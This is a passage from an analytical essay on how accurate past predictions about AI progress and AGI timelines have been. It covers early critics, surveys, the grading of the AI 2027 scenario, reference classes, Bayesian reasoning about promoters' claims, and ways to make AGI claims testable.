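The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this optimism in a 1965 report for RAND, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser expected to side with the researchers who dismissed the report, but after reading it he thought Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. He admits he read it knowing how the next 50 years had gone.

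Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the time, which relied on hand-written rules for manipulating symbols. Taken literally, these were bad predictions, because today's neural networks run on digital computers. Someone who now says that AI can't do something, but means that LLMs can't, is making the same mistake.

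Other critics were less accurate. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation requires intuition and that computers can't have it. He also seemed to argue that machine learning was impossible, though he admitted that some programs had learned to play checkers. Researchers have since built programs that translate well, without first settling whether computers can have intuition.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, has one of the best records from the period. In 1961 he suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components performed each function together and no single component had a simple job. This describes neural networks fairly well, although today's run as software on ordinary digital hardware. In 1963 he wrote that he didn't expect spectacular results from simulated nerve cells within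 a decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology, and AlexNet came 49 years later. Shannon was sceptical about existing methods, but he didn't conclude that all others would fail.

### How common was the optimism?

Most early AI papers contained no prediction of when human-level AI would arrive, and researchers who thought it was a century away had less reason to write about it. The surviving predictions may therefore make the field look more optimistic than it was.

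The optimists didn't convince everyone. At a panel in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person if somebody programmed it properly. John Pierce, who later chaired ALPAC, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

The earliest known survey, from 1972, covers 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. Only 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, a timetable like Simon's, while 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years and 42% thought it would take longer. The first two groups, about 59% of respondents, were too optimistic unless AGI had arrived by 2022. The survey may understate earlier optimism, since machine translation had already lost its funding by 1972.

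The AI boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems for narrow jobs. A collection of AI predictions that Muehlhauser consulted contains only three forecasts of human-level AI published by individuals between 1971 and 1992. In 1984, near the height of the excitement, senior researchers held a panel to warn that expectations were too high and introduced the phrase "AI winter" for what might follow.

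### Is AGI always 20 years away?

An earlier version of that collection is the main evidence for the joke that AGI is always 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead. They concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

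The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that Armstrong and Sotala apparently misread a column in their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument, not whether an expert had made it. Good and Ray Kurzweil, among others, therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

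| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These figures differ a great deal between groups, although some groups are very small. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away. This difference doesn't show which group was right. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose a career in it, which AI Impacts considers a plausible source of bias towards early dates. Another is that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

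Predictions tend to cluster around 20 years ahead, but almost two thirds fall outside the 10-to-25-year range. The sample is narrow. According to Muehlhauser, 46 of 65 forecasts by individuals came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The 1972 survey had 67 respondents but seems to count as a single prediction.

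Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. They found weak support for it, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

### Forecasts for 2025

Shorter-term forecasts are easier to check. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the year-end values of several measures of AI, and 421 people responded. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group was unusually optimistic about AI progress. Respondents could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer. The table shows the results as Epoch AI reports them.

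| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified: software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
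| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecast was too low on four of the five benchmarks, though only slightly on two of them. On average across the five, the 80% ranges contained the outcome about 81% of the time, which is very good calibration. But fewer than 40% of those who answered each question gave a usable range, and those who did may have been the more careful forecasters.

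The FrontierMath forecast looks more accurate than it was because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median forecast from after it was about 10% too high.

Revenue forecasts were the least accurate, partly because the starting value used an August figure for OpenAI. The correct total for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the correct total would have produced only $19.2 billion.

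AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three rises happened. Answering 50% each time would have given a slightly smaller average squared error (0.25 against 0.26), but three questions are too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

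The 30% figure reflects too much scepticism. Many respondents doubted that a model could meaningfully help people with only basic training create such a threat, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 reached that level. Epoch AI also cites a study in which biology experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) drastically underestimated this kind of help.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others did. The small difference in accuracy between the two groups was well within chance (p = 0.39). A year of benchmark results couldn't show which group was right about AGI.

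### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, went much further. Its lead author was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, companies automate coding and then AI research during 2027, which leads quickly to superintelligence.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by AI Futures Project, compares the pace of real events with the pace in the group's own scenario. If something that takes 12 months in the scenario takes 18 months in reality, the pace is 67%. The overall pace was about 65%, averaged across categories. A simple mean of the individual predictions would be 75%, but almost half of the predictions were about computing power, which the group considers less informative than capabilities.

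The biggest benchmark miss was SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario's forecast was 85% by mid-2025 and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation took about six months to reach $500 billion, instead of the predicted two, but its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The group graded most of its descriptive predictions as on pace, but admits that some were already true when it made them.

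The estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research scored only 17%. According to a comment on the newsletter Second Thoughts, this is mostly because the forecasters later decided that AI had helped less in early 2025 than they had assumed. Since the error was mostly in their starting point, the score is weak evidence of how fast that help was growing.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report that by August 2026 the graders had raised their estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%. The graders had also dropped some older predictions about benchmarks and computing, so the two grades aren't directly comparable. According to the longer copy of the post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the biggest error was about public concern over AI. China had also not merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, although the scenario has it do so.

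The forecasters have moved their dates both later and earlier. At the start of 2026, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying a story from The Guardian, reported that they now expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is an AI so useful for coding that a leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give it up. By August, his median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030.

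METR published its investigation of Anthropic in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of it, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

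In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. They all now expect an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

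Other well-informed people had also expected less. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The *AI 2027* forecasters were therefore too optimistic about 2025 and, if METR is right, their later models were too pessimistic about 2026. METR's estimate is much less certain than a revenue figure, though. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's staff disagreed about parts of the estimate, and Anthropic's redactions limited what they could publish.

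### Eight years of annual predictions

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has published about ten predictions for the following year in most editions since 2018. By its own grading, 33 of the first 69 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong (State of AI Report (2026)). The success rate is 48% if the partly right predictions count as wrong, 57% if they count as half right, and 67% if they count as right. The choice matters even more for the ten predictions from 2025, for which the same three methods give 20%, 45% and 70%. The predictions did not include probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration.

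In the editions up to 2024, the report's predictions were most accurate about what AI companies would do (75%, with half credit) and fairly accurate about research (63%). They were least accurate about geopolitics and investment (38% each). Each category had only four predictions, so one different result would change its rate by 25 percentage points.

Many of the report's wrong predictions were too early. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. That didn't happen by the deadline, though it did later. But the report was also too sceptical when it predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off because the robots had no real market.

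### Optimists and sceptics by name

Optimists' and skeptics' predictions can be compared fairly only if both sides give a date and a measurable outcome, which optimists have done more often. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none at the end of 2020.

In March 2022 Gary Marcus published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". GPT-4 came out a year later and was much better than earlier models at a wide range of tasks, so the title was wrong as a prediction that progress would stop. Marcus was more accurate about reliability, because GPT-4 still made things up. He gave no date by which progress should visibly stop, which makes the essay harder to grade than Musk's promise.

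HotNews.ro reports that Marcus has also dismissed *AI 2027* as fiction. His dismissal can't be compared with the scenario's 65% grade because it doesn't include a prediction of how fast AI would improve.

Company leaders can also make statements that are hard to grade. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but Sam Altman has said the company may completely fail to meet that goal. Without a stated probability, neither success nor failure would show whether he had judged the odds well.

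Anthropic predicted what it calls powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6% and criticised Anthropic for not making intermediate predictions that people could check sooner. If the deadline passes without powerful AI, Anthropic will have been wrong, but that one result won't show whether the right probability was 1%, 6% or 30%.

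*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. In June 2026, a grader on the Effective Altruism Forum rated three of its main predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge (*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026)). The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade. "On track" is a weak grade, since a prediction about 2027 that was on track in June 2026 could still fail.

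### Which questions people get wrong

Forecasts of benchmark scores one year ahead have been the most accurate, perhaps because forecasters had recent scores to extrapolate and developers were working to raise them. Even so, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose more slowly than AI Digest's respondents and *AI 2027* predicted, while scores on Cybench rose much faster than the respondents predicted.

Forecasters have been less accurate about effects outside the laboratory, and they have erred in both directions. Revenue grew faster than expected, while public concern grew more slowly. Musk's robotaxis were late, but *AI 2027* correctly predicted that AI personal assistants would struggle to find widespread use in 2025. Adjusting every forecast towards slower progress would have made those for revenue and most of the benchmarks less accurate.

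By 2012, 15 of the 95 AGI predictions collected by Armstrong and Sotala had failed and none had come true, but this doesn't mean the other 80 were also wrong. Suppose that in 2000 ten people each predicted a different date for AGI, at ten-year intervals from 2010 to 2100, and that AGI will arrive in 2050. By 2026, two of the predictions would have failed and none would have come true, even though the prediction of 2050 was correct.

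Until AGI arrives, a prediction that it will come by a certain date can only fail or remain open, while a prediction that it will never come can't be proved wrong. The optimists' failed predictions will therefore keep accumulating until then, whether AGI is three years away or 300.

Whether any prediction has been right also depends on how AGI is defined. If current systems count as AGI, as Chen and colleagues argue, and AGI arrived after 2022, then the 42% who said in 1972 that it would take more than 50 years were right.

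## How much should past errors count against a present claim?

How much past errors should count against today's AGI forecasts depends on which past forecasts they are compared with. Someone who groups them with the missed deadlines of the past has good reason to ignore them. But forecasts of falling technology costs have been fairly accurate, and if AGI forecasts belong with those, there is good reason to listen.

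Each choice of class gives a different probability, as with the builder's kitchens. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it affect other theories of probability, not only the theory that probabilities are frequencies, which people usually blame. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but they can't solve it for a single case. An insurer with a million drivers can check which groupings predict accidents best, but nobody can do that for the arrival of AGI.

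### One claim in three classes

If the claim that AGI will exist by the end of 2036 belongs with earlier promises of AGI, Laplace's rule gives it a 1 in 17 chance (6%) of being true, based on the 15 failures in Armstrong and Sotala's collection. But this figure mostly measures how many deadlines have passed.

The claim also belongs to the class of large research efforts. The programmes described earlier are too few and too famous to give a usable rate, but Davidson considered a broader class of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. Because a list of successes makes research look easier than it is, his conservative estimate is a 1 in 300 chance of AGI in the first year of work, and his optimistic estimate is 1 in 50. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, his method gives a chance of about 3% over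 the next ten years on the conservative estimate and 8% on the optimistic one.

The starting probability is higher if it is based on technologies that improve steadily. Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, applies Lindy's Law to AI progress, which he dates from about 2019. By that rule, a trend that has lasted seven years has a 7 in 17 chance, or 41%, of lasting another ten. Ten more years of progress might not be enough for AGI. If it had an even chance of being enough, the starting probability would be 21%.

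| Reference class | Basis for the number | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Promises of AGI | 15 missed deadlines, none met | 6% |
| Technologies a scientific field set out to build | Davidson's method, carried forward | 3% to 8% |
| Steadily improving technologies | Lindy's Law, with an assumed even chance that the trend is enough | 21% |

The highest figure is about eight times the lowest, and better data wouldn't necessarily narrow the gap. Davidson's best data concern famous mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year, yet he considers them the least informative of his four classes because proving a conjecture probably isn't much like building AGI. He calls all these arguments fairly weak. A reader of Epoch AI's summary called the idea of a "first trial" useless. Someone replied that the first-trial probability and the reference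 classes behind it largely determine the model's results. That is true, but it also makes the results no more reliable than the choice of classes.

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, would probably call all three rows analogies. He thinks a proper reference class needs a larger sample and a closer resemblance, and he complains that people use the good reputation of reference classes to justify much weaker reasoning, such as the feeling that AGI sounds like science fiction. A critical reviewer still found the broader idea of an outside view useful, and would only have asked people to specify what they mean by it.

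Davidson's method gives one way to calculate how much the failure so far should count. If the chance of success in the first year is 1 in N, the chance in the next year after F years of failure is 1 in (N + F). Someone who started at 1 in 300 in 1956 would be at 1 in 370 after 70 years of failure, a fall of less than a fifth. Someone who started at 1 in 2 would be at 1 in 72. Seventy years without AGI therefore greatly lower the estimate of someone who expected it to be easy, but only slightly lower that of someone who expected it to take centuries.

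### What a promoter's word is worth

The failure of earlier predictions is a different kind of evidence, because it concerns the people who made them. Likelihood ratios show what it can and can't do. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

and odds of x to 1 are a probability of x/(1 + x). All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose you give the claim a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, and assume that promoters of AI make confident claims 95% of the time when they are right and 80% of the time when they are wrong. Their confidence then has a likelihood ratio of 95/80, or about 1.19, which raises your probability to just under 12%. Suppose you also judge the measured progress to be five times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 1/9 × 1.19 × 5, or about 0.66, and the probability is about 40%.

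| Starting probability | Promoters' ratio | Progress ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.19 | 5 | 40% |
| 3% | 1.19 | 5 | 16% |
| 21% | 1.19 | 5 | 61% |
| 10% | 1 (equally confident when wrong) | 5 | 36% |
| 10% | 4.75 (confident only 20% of the time when wrong) | 5 | 73% |
| 10% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 10% | 1.19 | 1 | 12% |

A poor record moves the promoters' ratio towards 1, so you learn almost nothing from what they say. It doesn't move the ratio below 1, because their confidence would count against the claim only if they were confident more often when wrong than when right, and a history of constant hype doesn't show that. Someone who ignores the promoters still ends up at 36%, because nearly all of the increase came from measured progress.

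It is easy to count the same evidence twice when several promoters make the same claim. Promoters read the same results and talk to the same investors, so the tenth adds very little to the first. If ten promoters were independent, each with a ratio of 1.19, their combined ratio would be about 5.6. Promoters may also be confident because of measured progress that you are about to include separately.

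Sceptics can also put odds on their views, as Marcus did in 2022 in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*. He called the failures of large models "evidence (not proof)" that the field should consider alternatives. He put the chance that AI needed a paradigm shift at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, while Alexander put it at 60%, or 1.5 to 1. Their estimates were closer than the tone of their dispute suggested, since a single piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 would have moved Alexander to Marcus's number.

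### Sceptics who were wrong

Believers often answer the list of failed promises by citing doubts that also proved wrong. In October 1903, the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later. Wilbur Wright had told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the first nuclear reactor ran nine years later.

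These cases show that an expert's doubt does not settle the matter. But they are weak evidence of how often doubters are wrong, because people remember the predictions that make good stories. Few people, for example, quote the engineers who correctly doubted that nuclear explosives would be widely used for mining by 2000.

Suppose sceptics made 1,000 predictions and 900 were right. If writers keep repeating half of the 100 errors but only 1% of the correct predictions, readers will see 50 wrong predictions and nine right ones, so a 10% error rate will look like 85%. Writers also repeat failed promises about AI more often than fulfilled ones, and people have exaggerated some of the failures.

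Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm couldn't reasonably be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since played it against people. But Dreyfus was largely right about the AI methods of the 1960s, so someone who judged him by the ping-pong claim alone would have dismissed a good argument.

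### The monkey and the moon

That argument also challenges the ratio of 5 for measured progress. Dreyfus accused AI researchers of the "first-step fallacy", a phrase he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, explains that Dreyfus meant the belief that any improvement in a program, however small, moves it along a continuous line that ends in AI. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was progressing towards the moon. Mitchell found people describing the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as such steps.

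Dreyfus's argument implies that we might see the same improvement in test scores whether or not a company's design leads to AGI. If so, the progress ratio is close to 1, and the result in the example falls from 40% to about 12%.

The best reply is that early success may be a step towards the goal, though it may not be. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose only about 12 metres in 1926, but it was a step towards the moon. Many monkeys climb higher than that, so height alone would not have shown the rocket's promise. The rocket carried its own oxygen and needed nothing to hold on to, so the same method could work above the atmosphere. We don't understand general intelligence well enough to judge whether the methods behind LLMs could extend to it in the same way, which is why people argue about test scores instead.

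How much a test score means depends on what the test measures. By 2021 the best AI systems had beaten the human scores on benchmarks named after reading comprehension and language understanding, and news outlets reported in headlines that computers could read better than people. Mitchell objects that the systems could often score well by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions, without having the ability the benchmark was named after. She wrote before ChatGPT, so her account of what AI can't do is out of date, but her objection still applies to any new test.

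METR tries to measure something more meaningful, which it calls a time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the software tasks that the system completes half the time. GPT-4's was about four minutes. On METR's chart, horizons have grown exponentially for years. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI systems than shorter ones. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

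Any discounting of the chart should therefore apply mainly to that early stretch. Later gains required systems to solve tasks that really were harder for them. But the tasks are all related to software, and METR used expert estimates of human time for 29% of them because it lacked valid measurements. Someone could accept every point on the chart and still think the progress ratio for AGI is 2 rather than 5, which would make the final probability 21%.

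### When will the curve flatten?

Another common argument is that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises quickly and then levels off. An epidemic, for example, slows when it runs out of people to infect. The usual formula is

height at time t = ceiling / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where k sets the speed and t₀ is the inflection point, when growth stops accelerating. Long before t₀, this curve is almost identical to an exponential, so early data reveal very little about the ceiling. At t₀, the curve has reached exactly half of it.

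In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. The curve's inflection point was June 6, 2025, eight months before their paper. Under their formula, no AI system could ever have a time horizon more than twice the curve's value on that date. The sigmoid matched the data much more closely than METR's exponential did, with an average squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues point out that the two fits aren't directly comparable, because each minimised a different kind of error.

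They also model an AI system's capability as the product of its base model and the reasoning training that developers began adding in 2024. Each part follows its own sigmoid, and growth in the newer one can hide a slowdown in the older one. Their fit puts the inflection point in November 2024 for base models and in June 2026 for reasoning. Further exponential progress would then need another breakthrough.

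Alexander gives the paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" because the next model released beat its curve. His other winners are forecasts that solar power's growth would slow and United Nations forecasts that falling birth rates would level off. Forecasters repeated these predictions year after year while the trends continued. He agrees that exponentials end, but says we can't infer from this when they will end. Without a better theory, he would use Lindy's Law, which gives a 22% chance that the trend lasts less than two more years.

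He is a little unfair to Ge and colleagues, who called continued exponential growth plausible and said they were showing how fragile exponential forecasts are, not making a rigorous forecast of their own. His hall of fame has the same selection problem as the list of wrong sceptics, since it includes only people who predicted the end of a trend too early. He does mention a trend that ended, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one.

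Still, his reply defeats the slogan "It must flatten eventually", which is compatible with flattening next month or long after AGI. A real argument needs a limit and a reason for it, which Ge and colleagues gave with their two-part model. Their date looks wrong, but the mechanism could still be right. If so, it would weaken the direct claim much more than the indirect one, because a successor design could start a new curve, as jet engines did when propellers reached their limit.

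Lindy's Law has the opposite gap. It estimates how long the trend will last and leaves out how far away AGI is.

### People who profit from their predictions

Elon Musk was selling cars when he made his 2019 promise about robotaxis. People reasonably discount such claims, because someone who makes money from optimism will often sound confident when wrong. In the example, this raises the 80% and brings the promoters' ratio closer to 1. Once the ratio reaches 1, however, more suspicion of someone's motives is no reason to lower the probability further.

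This suspicion also applies to more people than those who raise it usually admit. LeCun has raised about a billion dollars for a different design, and Chollet has his own laboratory, so both may benefit if investors lose faith in LLMs, though that doesn't make them wrong either. Kokotajlo warns that people who correct for bias in this way tend to choose the size of the correction by intuition and forget biases in the other direction.

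Employees of AI companies have a financial interest, but they also see results that outsiders don't. Outsiders can't easily tell which affects the employees' forecasts more. It is more useful to check whether speakers stand to lose something if they are wrong. Marcus offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AGI would not exist by 2029, and reported that Musk hadn't replied. The offer is stronger evidence than another essay would be that Marcus believes what he says, though it doesn't show that he is right.

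A promoter's doubts can be much more informative than their confidence. In the example, promoters make no confident claim only 5% of the time when they are right, but 20% of the time when they are wrong. Their silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 and would lower a 10% probability to less than 3%. The same arithmetic explains why Altman's bet on a better architecture attracted so much attention, although he didn't say that the present one would fail.

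### When believers owe an explanation

Sceptics often ask believers to explain why past errors don't apply to them. This is fair when the sceptic names an error that believers could repeat. The 1954 translation demonstration, for instance, used simple, selected sentences, so it is reasonable to ask who chose the tasks in a new demonstration. Believers can answer by pointing to tests that somebody else designed and kept secret.

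AI developers can now answer some of the objections based on past errors. According to Mitchell, expert systems failed partly because specialists relied on common sense that they never wrote into the rules. LLM developers don't depend on specialists to write rules, so that problem needn't recur. Her objection about statistical patterns is harder to answer, because a system trained on vast amounts of text may have seen something similar to almost any test.

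Past errors count most against a forecast that depends on the forecaster's judgement. If a chief executive says AGI is two years away and offers no evidence that others can check, a record of missed deadlines is a good reason not to trust the forecast. Herbert Simon's mistakes in 1960 matter much less if the forecast relies on public measurements. The relevant errors are then the ones people made with similar measurements, such as mistaking a high score for a general ability.

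Citing past errors against a present claim becomes unfair when no evidence could answer the objection. "People have always been wrong about this" will be as true on the day before AGI arrives as it was in 1970. A sceptic who relies on this argument should be able to say what evidence would show that the present case is different.

Sceptics should give the same kind of explanation. Carlini's list of supposed limits that LLMs had already partly crossed is also a record of failed predictions, so anyone who proposes a new limit should explain why it will last longer. Alexander asks sceptics either to describe how the trend will end or to explain why they reject Lindy's Law as a default. That is a fair request of someone who says AI will never reach a certain level, but too much to ask of someone who only doubts that it will, because a person can reasonably keep their estimate at 10% without knowing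 what would stop the trend.

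## Which tests can be applied before the outcome is known?

Believers and sceptics can keep asking each other for better explanations indefinitely, so it helps to agree on some checks. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) offers a scheme for analysing AI predictions before their outcomes are known. The paper repeats the mistaken comparison of experts with non-experts that AI Impacts corrected, but the scheme doesn't depend on it.

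### Taking the claims apart

Armstrong and colleagues first sort predictions by type. A prediction can give a date or an outcome, or describe a scenario in which one thing follows if another happens. It can also propose a plan that will reach some goal if people carry it out, or make a general statement about the field, such as that AI needs a new theory of knowledge. They then look at what supports the prediction, which may be a causal model, a trend with no agreed cause, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument, or expert or non-expert judgement.

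The direct claim, that scaling and refining today's designs will lead to AGI, is a plan. Its support comes mostly from trends, along with experts' judgement that those trends lead to AGI. The indirect claim, that funded research will find another design if today's fall short, is a scenario. It relies on judgement and comparisons with past research, because new designs appear too rarely to form a trend.

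Predictions can also be tested for hidden assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and checking whether the pattern behind a prediction would still have held. If investors had lost interest in AI in 2020, LLMs would almost certainly have improved more slowly, so anyone who extends the trend in their abilities is also assuming that spending will keep growing. If Google had kept the transformer secret in 2017, other companies might have needed years to find something as good, so the indirect claim depends on useful ideas still spreading between organisations. That is a less safe assumption now than it was in 2017.

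They also distinguish grind from insight. Grind is steady work on a problem that people are confident they can solve with enough effort and resources, so its timing is fairly predictable. An insight is an unexpected idea, and its timing is much harder to predict. According to the direct claim, reaching AGI is a matter of grind, while according to the indirect claim, it requires an insight first and then a good deal of grind to scale that insight up.

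Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. About 52% said AGI needs a fundamental discovery, 19% said current methods are enough, and 26% said they might be. Yet 66% said that AGI already exists or will within five years. At least 19 respondents must therefore have said both that AGI needs a discovery and that it will exist within five years or already does. They either expect the discovery very soon or hadn't thought about how the two answers fit together. The sample is too small and too loosely chosen to represent the field.

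Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a goal that needs insight. If the proof announced in November 2026 holds up, a mathematician and an LLM reached that goal twelve years later. Perhaps AI can turn some problems of insight into problems of grind by trying more ideas than people have time for, but one proof is weak evidence for that.

A claim can pass every check in Armstrong and colleagues' scheme and still be false. Their example is the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, the meeting that gave AI its name. The organisers, who included Shannon and Minsky, knew computers well and broke the problem into sensible parts. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as language and abstraction. Armstrong and colleagues think this would have looked like the most reliable AI prediction of its time, but it was wildly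 wrong.

### Rewriting the claims so that someone can judge them

A claim needs a definition, a date and a judge. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) shows how much the definition matters. It asked some researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks and the dates should be close. In the next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

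The form of the question also affects the forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers the 2023 survey, reports that researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% put that point 17 years away. Researchers asked instead for the chance by fixed years gave answers that put it 34 years away. Anyone comparing two forecasts should check that both answered the same question in the same form.

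Here is one way to rewrite both claims, using the ten-faculty test that Burnell and colleagues proposed.

| Claim | Vague version | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Scaling will get us to AGI. | By the end of 2036, a system built by further training an LLM, or by adding software to one, will beat the median adult on all ten faculties. |
| Indirect | If LLMs don't work, the money will find something that does. | If no such system has passed by the end of 2036, one built on a different kind of network will have passed by then, and its inventors will have relied on money, staff or computers from the LLM boom. |

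The judge should be an organisation with no stake in any AI company, and both sides should name it in advance. It should also say beforehand how it would rule on awkward cases, most obviously a model that keeps changing its parameters while in use. Under the wording in the table, such a model counts as support for the direct claim if its developer began with an existing LLM.

Armstrong and colleagues point out that rewriting a claim tends to weaken it, because it reveals possible futures that the original only seemed to rule out. They also warn against broadening an opponent's claim and narrowing one's own. A supporter of the direct claim might object that the table makes it too demanding by requiring all ten faculties. This objection is fair, and it should be settled before the outcome is known.

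The indirect version is harder to test, because almost any inventor in 2036 will have used something the boom paid for, if only a cheap second-hand chip. A judge could confirm that and still not know whether the inventor would have succeeded without it.

### Asking for two forecasts

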